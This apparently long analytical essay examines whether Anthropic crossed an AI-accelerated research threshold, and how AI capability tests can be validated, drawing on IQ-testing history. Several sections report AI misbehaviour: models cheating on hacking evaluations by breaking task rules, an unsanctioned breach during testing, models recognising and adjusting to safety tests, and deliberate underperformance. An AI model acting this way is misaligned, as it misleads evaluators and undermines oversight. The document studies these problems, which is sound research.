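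In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation, that OpenAI and Anthropic may each have had the same one-time speed-up from a new training method, with Anthropic's coming later. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Nobody credited AI agents, which were not yet good enough to help much. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025.

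If this is right, Anthropic has met the first half of its threshold but not the second. A new training method should raise the pace once, while growing help from AI should keep raising it. A year of scattered scores is too little to tell these causes apart, especially if AI's contribution has been steady.

Cotra accepts METR's view of the cause, though she took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted material. She argues that the researchers themselves must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. Progress comes from larger training runs and better methods. If compute growth normally supplies a third to a half of progress and holds steady, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

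Researchers also need compute for their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute are about equally important, so that the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling that rate would then take 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. She raises her estimate to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

Anthropic employees informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But these are self-reports, which METR had already found unreliable. When Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that the gain was equivalent to employees doing everything four times as fast. Cotra's calculation also gives anyone who finds a tenfold speed-up implausible a reason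 to doubt that AI caused the doubling, or that the pace doubled at all.

### Research that is hard to score

METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, but news reports sometimes omitted this qualification. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier.

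On 20 November METR published an update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long people take to do it. The length of task that leading models could complete had been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, tasks have to become eight times as long each year to stay equally demanding. In the update, METR added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the original ones. Paying experts to spend weeks on a task so that they can be timed is expensive, but estimating how long they would take is less reliable.

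Many research skills are also hard to score. A computer can check whether a program works, but not whether a new line of research is worth pursuing. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An index made mostly of checkable tasks leaves out the skills that are hard to score, so a doubling on the index doesn't necessarily mean that every ability research requires is improving twice as fast.

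### A ratio of 1.97

The disagreement about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July was mostly about wording, because METR and Anthropic had similar numbers. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code for the company's products and internal systems. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it did so with noticeably less conviction, and its best task-based tests had saturated.

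METR read a private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

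Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But nobody can measure this ratio precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, and "not yet" suggested a wider margin than the private report supported. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

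The definition of the baseline is also open to dispute. METR used the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. METR's ratio is too low if AI was already speeding up research in 2025, because its baseline is then too fast for the policy's purpose, but too high if progress was unusually quick for part of that period for other reasons.

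In early November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not because of what it had observed from current ones.

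The July definition allows this, because it counts expected progress as well as observed progress. Anthropic could therefore accept the classification without agreeing with METR about the July models. But the definition also counted expected progress in August, when Anthropic's central estimate was already just below two. Unless Anthropic expected progress to slow, its August position is hard to reconcile with its own definition.

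### Who may see the evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Cotra, the redacted passages include METR's reasons for believing that AI was the main cause. Outsiders can check the ratio against the published scores, but they have to trust METR on the second half of the threshold, which is whether AI was the main cause.

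Access to the full evidence might not settle the matter. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remain very uncertain about it.

Anthropic has a serious reason for secrecy, because publishing methods that speed up research could make the danger worse. Secrecy also protects its commercial advantage, and outsiders cannot tell how much each redaction serves each purpose. METR's independence was also limited. It took no payment for the November assessment, but Anthropic decided what to redact. For the May review, Anthropic had held a general right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

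Mowshowitz thinks Congress should obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Anthropic has proposed a different kind of openness in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations the same kind of access its internal risk teams have.

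Some information about unreleased models has reached the public in other ways. In his December article on pretraining loss, Kaplan mentioned an internal model with an AECI of 186.3. Seth Lifland (2026) pointed out in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model, scored 179.4. At the recent rate of about 29 points a year, which dprkay took from METR's graph, the gap equals almost three months of progress.

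## How far the comparison holds, and proposals to validate AI tests

An index such as Anthropic's combines results on many tasks into one number, as an IQ test does. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) drew on this similarity to compare IQ tests with benchmarks, the sets of tasks and scoring rules that researchers use to rank AI systems. They concluded that the designers of both face ethical choices that look purely technical.

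### The argument of *Making Intelligence*

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li start from the "thick concept", one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone open-minded describes how they treat evidence and praises them for it. "Intelligent" works the same way, so deciding which abilities belong in a test of intelligence requires deciding which abilities matter.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li apply this first to the choice of tasks. The SuperGLUE benchmark averages results on eight language tasks into one score, presented as a measure of progress towards general language understanding. HELM's designers later chose tasks that represent socially important uses of language models, reported several measures for each, and said what they had left out. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li prefer HELM's approach because it makes the choice of tasks visible.

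A test's designers must also decide which outcomes its scores should predict. Psychologists checked IQ scores against school results, jobs and health because people care about those things.

The last part of the argument is about early choices that become hard to reverse. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li note, as Brian Simon did, that teaching low scorers less well can make the first scores look right. They see a similar risk in benchmarks. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, involved matching sequences of text. This may have favoured the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and drawn money and researchers away from its rivals.

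The claim about tasks is hard to dispute. Terman and Merrill chose tasks partly to equalise the scores of boys and girls, and the indices that track AI research ability consist mostly of tasks that a computer can check. The claim about early choices is weaker for AI than for schools. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li acknowledge that nobody knows how other designs would have done with the same investment, and transformers also succeed at many tasks unlike those in GLUE.

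Their comparison also concerns tests on which developers want high scores, whereas a high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation may bring delays and expense. For these evaluations, the most useful part of *Making Intelligence* is its argument, which philosophers call inductive risk, that the more harm a mistake would do, the more that harm should influence how much evidence people demand before acting. But Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li hold that once designers have settled the tasks and standards, only evidence, and not evaluators' values, should decide what a test found.

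### Whether tests only confirm one another

Akbay's charge that intelligence testers reasoned in a circle is more damaging. He accepts that every young science has to improve rough instruments without a finished theory, but he thinks intelligence testing never got beyond that stage, and he calls the result "degenerate bootstrapping". In 1937, Terman and Merrill compared their own method to lifting oneself over a fence by one's bootstraps, because they had to assume how intelligence was distributed before they could build a scale with equal units.

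Akbay's later examples are more telling. The psychologist Alan Kaufman based a new test on theories of how the brain processes information. Critics complained that it did not measure the abilities described by a leading theory, which psychologists had derived from correlations between earlier tests. Researchers who look for intelligence in brain scans often judge a brain measurement by how well it correlates with IQ. School grades are not a fully independent check either, because examinations resemble intelligence tests.

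Defenders reply that the scores predict performance outside the test. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019) combined 630 samples of people who had taken an American aptitude battery. General mental ability predicted supervisors' ratings, production records, performance on work samples, instructors' ratings and grades, though not all equally well. The production records are the best answer to Akbay, because a count of a worker's output does not resemble an examination or depend on a supervisor's opinion.

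Cognitive ability tests predict job performance less well than psychologists once believed. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people. The average correlation between ability and job performance was 0.16, or 0.22 after correcting for unreliable performance ratings and, in some studies, for a narrow range of scores. An influential 1998 estimate was 0.51, and a 2022 reanalysis of twentieth-century data lowered it to 0.31. Psychologists still disagree about the corrections.

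Even a correlation of 0.22 refutes the claim that the scores predict only other scores. But it does not show what ability accounts for the prediction, which is Akbay's deeper complaint.

Tests closer to the work sometimes predict better. *Scientific Impact and Its Role in Scientific Reasoning* describes a study of first-year graduate students in psychology. Their three general scores on an American admissions test correlated 0.24 to 0.26 with their grades, while their psychology score correlated 0.36. This is a reason to rely more on an AI test that imitates the feared activity than on a general index.

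### Outcomes that could check the score

The Navy could check its test against the later careers of wrongly admitted recruits, but AI evaluators cannot responsibly release a dangerous model to see whether a test was right. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could make AI systems hard to control. None gave strong evidence that its results would hold outside the experiment. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to get such evidence for the most dangerous abilities.

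Some abilities are easier to check than others. If a model reports a flaw in Firefox, Mozilla's engineers can check whether the flaw exists, whatever the model scored on a benchmark. The comparison with IQ testing therefore holds better for finding software flaws than for building weapons.

Evidence from ordinary use must also be interpreted carefully. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses self-driving cars as an example. California collected reports of how often the cars' automated driving disengaged during testing, but these reports can't be used to rank the companies because each company chose its own roads and conditions. A study of Waymo's cars was more informative because it compared crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers. However, severe crashes are so rare that it takes hundreds of millions of miles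 to show a difference in how often they happen.

Catastrophes involving AI would be rarer still. If a model created a 2% chance of one each year, 98% of years would pass without any sign that the model was dangerous.

### Who pays for mistakes, and who owns the test

When a test of people gives a wrong result, the person who took it often suffers most. A child wrongly refused a grammar school place lost the academic education it offered, and a death row prisoner whose IQ is overestimated may be executed. When evaluators miss a dangerous capability in an AI model, the victims may be people who had no part in the test. A false alarm costs the company money and denies a useful tool to its customers, including people who would have used it to repair software or study disease.

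These differences justify different standards of proof. A state that wants to execute someone should meet a demanding standard because a mistake would be irreversible. A company that wants to release a model without safeguards should meet a similar standard because the public would bear the worst result, but a company that wants to add a safeguard needs less evidence.

In both fields, the owners of tests have had an interest in the results. In 1976 a harder scale would have left the armed forces with fewer recruits. Kentucky's teachers could earn bonuses when scores rose. An AI company often writes and runs the tests for a model it sells. It can have reason to want either a high or a low score, because a high score on a hacking test is both an advertisement for the model and a reason to restrict it.

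Outsiders can check some of this work. When the American government's AI testing centre, CAISI, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, it first reproduced the developer's own results on a science benchmark to make sure it had set the model up correctly. Such checks are easiest when the developer publishes the model itself. They can confirm a score, but not that the developer chose the right test.

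### Ageing norms and repeated tests

American IQ norms became too easy by about 0.3 points a year, so an error of one standard deviation took about fifty years to build up. AI tests can go out of date within months. Uuk and colleagues covered systems available up to mid-2025 and noted that these were already a generation behind. The human results used for comparison also go out of date, because people without access to the tested model may be getting better at using other AI tools.

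An AI evaluator can repeat a test hundreds of times, each time on a fresh copy of the model, whereas a child remembers last week's questions. This repetition makes random error small. If a model passes 50% of 475 independent attempts, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points.

Repeating a test does not remove an error that affects every attempt, such as the outdated norms in Joseph Smith's case or, for an AI model, answers that may have been in its training data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites studies in which trivial changes, such as new names in an arithmetic problem, greatly altered models' scores. A model can therefore score almost the same every time on one version of a test and very differently on another.

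### Whether a failed test means anything

Evaluators often say that a capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with better tools, more attempts or different instructions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore switches off developers' cyber safeguards and allows internet access in some tests, to find out what a capable attacker could get from the model.

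Binet had a similar reason for marking some failures as timidity or distraction. Justice Alito relied on much the same idea when he treated high IQ scores as more trustworthy than low ones. The idea has the same weakness when applied to AI tests, because an AI system can also pass for the wrong reason. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks.

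How much evaluators can learn from a pass or a failure depends on how often capable models would pass the test and how often incapable ones would. Suppose that before testing a model, evaluators think there is a 20% chance it has some ability.

| Kind of test | Capable model passes | Incapable model passes | Chance of ability after a pass | Chance of ability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
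| Strong elicitation, passes checked | 95% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| Weak elicitation, passes checked | 40% | 1% | 91% | 13% |
| Strong elicitation, passes not checked | 95% | 15% | 61% | 1% |

After weak elicitation, a failure reduces the chance only from 20% to 13%, which supports the usual warning. After strong elicitation, it reduces the chance to about 1%, so the failure is very informative. But evaluators have difficulty knowing whether the elicitation was strong. They can ask a second team to try to do better, but someone may still find a better method after release.

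A genuine pass also sets a lower bound on ability only for the task tested. The models' high scores on written virology questions did not show how much they would help novices in a laboratory.

### Cheating in tests of hacking ability

In July 2026 AISI published the best evidence so far that AI systems try to pass tests by breaking the rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tasks in which a model must hack into a simulated computer system to find a short code. Each task had rules about what the model could do, and nobody told the models to cheat. AISI counted any attempt to reach the goal by breaking those rules as cheating, whether or not it worked and without assuming that the model intended to deceive.

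A separate AI monitor read the record of each run. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false accusations and checked it against cases that staff had found by hand. The monitor probably missed some attempts to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports the rates for five models over 475 runs each. The last column shows the uncertainty from chance alone, assuming the runs were independent.

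| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11% to 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 10% to 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 9% to 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 6% to 12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 5% to 10% |

AISI found no clear link between how capable models are and how often they cheat, and suspects that training methods matter more. When asked about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, so their own accounts are a poor way to check a result.

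Undetected cheating would make a score too high. If GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 50% of its runs, and every attempt at cheating had produced a pass it would not otherwise have earned, its pass rate without cheating would have been about 37%. That is a worst case, assuming the monitor caught every attempt. AISI's staff also read the records behind its published capability results and believe no successful cheating remains in them. But the checking takes time, and AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

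A model that passes a test by cheating may still be dangerous. If it broke into a system without permission, it failed the intended task but showed real hacking ability. Evaluators need to record the failure and the ability separately.

People cheat on tests too, and some military recruiters coached applicants. But a schoolchild who cheats does not usually endanger anyone outside the exam room. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face on their own during safety testing.

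### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, an AI system's recognition that it is being tested, need not by itself invalidate a test of ability, since people nearly always know when they are taking one. It is a bigger problem when evaluators want to learn how a model would behave in ordinary use, just as a driving examiner would have trouble identifying a learner who speeds only when alone.

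In June 2026 Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, published a study of Chinese models. The study used a test developed by Anthropic that puts a model in a fictional situation where its goals or continued operation are under threat (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*). The researchers measured how often models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI showed awareness of the test. Chinese models had shown almost no such awareness only months earlier.

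Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 scored 39%, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 17%, according to *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, a notice for a talk on the findings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80%.

The Next Web reports that Kimi both recognised the test and adjusted its responses in 60% of cases, but the notice mentions only awareness. The difference matters because a result is still meaningful when a model recognises the test, unless the model behaves better because of it, which makes the result too favourable.

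Experiments disagree about how often recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* describes a study of eight models that reason in writing before they answer. Researchers inserted or removed remarks about being in a test and compared results on four benchmarks covering safety, alignment, moral reasoning and political opinion. Most effects were small, though a few models changed moderately on particular benchmarks.

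By contrast, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers reduced models' awareness of the test, and less common when they increased it. Both results may be right, because the researchers used different models and tests. Removing a model's written remark about being tested also may not remove whatever led the model to make it. Until researchers can distinguish between these explanations, good behaviour in an obviously artificial test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

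The main worry about a dangerous-capability evaluation is that a model might recognise the test and deliberately do badly. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* warns policymakers that awareness enables some models to do this. But in January 2026 the law firm CMS summarised AISI's research in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?*, reporting that models could underperform when researchers prompted them to and that AISI had no evidence of their attempting it spontaneously. In December 2025 AISI had published a comparison of ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance.

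CMS also says that deliberate underperformance is not typical of people. Yet Binet already worried that children would feign weakness, and courts worry that prisoners will do the same to avoid execution. To detect this, psychologists sometimes add tasks so easy that nearly anyone who tries can pass them.

The difference is therefore one of degree. An applicant who fakes a low score affects one decision, but a company may release millions of copies of a model after a single set of tests. If the model held back on those tests, every copy would have an ability that the tests missed.

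### Statistical estimates of what tests measure

Some researchers hope to separate a model's abilities from the faults of individual benchmarks. According to Kearns, existing methods do this badly. Psychologists' methods explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities, but they don't account for model size. Larger models do better on almost everything, so the "ability" these methods find is largely a measure of size. Computer scientists' methods account for size but treat scores as if they contained no measurement error.

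Kearns combined the psychologists' method with the computer scientists' method. In his statistical model, a language model's size influences a small number of abilities, and those abilities produce its scores, with some error. He fitted the statistical model to results from a public leaderboard. It described the results better than the psychologists' method and predicted scores on left-out tasks better than the computer scientists' method.

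This is an improvement, because a method that equates size with mathematical ability would underestimate a small model trained especially well in mathematics. But Kearns checked his predictions only against other benchmark scores, so Akbay's charge still applies until someone shows that the estimated abilities also predict results outside benchmarks, such as whether programmers accept a model's code.

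### Scoring the studies themselves

Uuk and colleagues propose a rubric for judging how much a study shows. Three of them independently rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, covered all of it, and applied outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote. They then combined the ratings with the direction of the finding and placed each property on a scale from "highly implausible" to "highly plausible".

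Overall, they rated loss of control "weakly plausible", a description of the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. They gave deception the same rating, for example, because several experiments had found it, but only in artificial settings.

The rubric makes such judgments easier to challenge but does not remove them. The verdict on situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was "weakly implausible". Stricter scoring would have made it "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible". An official who saw only the final label would not know how easily different scoring could change it.

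Caban focuses on how individual tests are scored. In a survey of 55 papers on AI agents, he found that 26 did not report how well their scorers agreed beyond chance. He proposes requiring agreement of at least 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, for scores that determine whether a company may release a system. The rule is sensible, but even perfect agreement between scorers doesn't show that a test measures the right thing.

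Caban also argues that losses of validity compound. If a test loses 30% of the valid information in its tasks, 20% in its simulated users and 25% in its scoring, then 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%, remains. He calls this a rule of thumb, and it should be treated as one, because nobody has a unit for "valid information" and the three faults may overlap or reinforce one another. It is still a useful warning that three moderate faults can combine into a serious one.

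### Randomised trials and outside assessors

A trial that randomly gives some people access to AI measures uplift directly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines under five principles. Four of the principles concern whether the trial measures the right ability, whether AI caused the difference, whether the result applies elsewhere and whether the statistics support it. The fifth requires enough openness for others to check and repeat the work. The guidelines also cover problems specific to AI, such as a company updating the model during the trial or participants in the comparison group secretly using AI.

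The guidelines' significance level for new claims that AI caused an effect is harder to apply to dangerous capabilities. They set it at 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This reduces false alarms, but a trial then typically needs about 70% more participants to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect. The stricter level makes sense for a claim that AI improves teaching. But a company would miss real dangers if it treated every result that fell short of that level as proof of safety. The guidelines also call for estimates and confidence intervals, which would make that mistake easier to see.

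Giving outside assessors access to a company's internal data addresses the company's interest in the result. Lin and colleagues write that the developer usually has the best data and also the strongest reason to interpret it favourably. They suggest an "evaluation contract", a statement, made before anyone interprets the data, of the ability in question, the outcome measured, the number of opportunities for failure, the conditions of use and the standard of comparison. METR's access to Anthropic's unreleased models shows how useful inside evidence can be, though redactions kept readers from checking much of it. Assessors can find errors and omissions, but access alone does not make an artificial task realistic.

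### A validity argument for one threshold

An invented example shows how these proposals could fit together. A company promises to restrict any model that at least doubles the share of people with basic programming skills who can break into an ordinary company's network. It recruits 200 volunteers and builds copies of such networks. Half the volunteers, chosen at random, may use the model. Twenty-four of those with the model break in, compared with ten of those without it.

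| Inference | Claim | Evidence needed | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| From answers to score | AI users succeeded 2.4 times as often | Judges who do not know who used AI agree on the results and reject successes that broke the rules | Undetected cheating; a change in the model during the trial |
| From score to construct | The model gives novices at least twice the ability to break into networks | Similar results on networks built by another team | The networks resemble published exercises |
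| From construct to prediction | More real companies would suffer break-ins | Trials with active defenders; incident rates after earlier releases | Criminals may be more persistent than volunteers; real defences may be better |
| From prediction to policy | The company should restrict the model | Benefits to defenders; evidence that restrictions would keep the ability from attackers | Attackers may get the same help from another model |

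The first step already leaves much uncertainty. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.2 to 4.8, so the trial does not establish that the model doubles success. The *P* value for the difference between the groups is about 0.008, above the guidelines' threshold of 0.005. But if there was no prior reason to favour any value of the ratio, there is about a 70% chance that the true ratio is at least 2.

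The company then has to weigh the risk of missing a real danger against the risk of restricting the model unnecessarily. Suppose it judges that the first mistake would be nine times as bad as the second, and that restriction would prevent the harm. It should restrict the model if the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, so a 70% chance clearly justifies restriction.

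It would be much harder to rule out a danger from the model, so small trials are more useful for raising an alarm. Even if only 12 volunteers had succeeded with AI, against 10 without it, the chance that AI truly doubles the success rate would still be about 10%. With 2,000 volunteers and the same success rates, that chance would be almost zero.

The later steps need other evidence. If the simulated networks had no defenders, adding volunteers would not show what happens on defended networks. Even a perfect trial would not show that restricting this model would do much good if attackers could already get a free one with the same ability.

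### The cost of waiting

Evidence of this quality takes time to produce. The laboratory trial in biology ran in the summer of 2025, and its results appeared the following February. If the length of task that leading models can complete doubled every four months, it would quadruple in eight. Axios reports that the pace of development and the cost of computing also make it harder for evaluators to keep up. If governments required validated tests before any safeguard, they would often be deciding about models that companies had already replaced.

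Uuk and colleagues reject that requirement. They argue that weak evidence of a possibly irreversible harm is "not grounds for inaction", and that regulators should not demand equally mature evidence for every kind of risk. They also warn against taking resources away from dangers supported by stronger evidence.

The objection is a good reason not to require validation before adding safeguards, but it does not justify removing safeguards from a model because it did poorly on an unvalidated test. A company can restrict a model on weak evidence and run the better trial while the restriction is in place.

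A rule that requires strong evidence before lifting a restriction could make the restriction permanent if nobody can ever get such evidence about the most dangerous abilities. The restriction would keep hindering defenders and researchers, even though it may have been unnecessary. A fixed review date would at least require the company to explain what it had learned since and why the restriction still did more good than harm.
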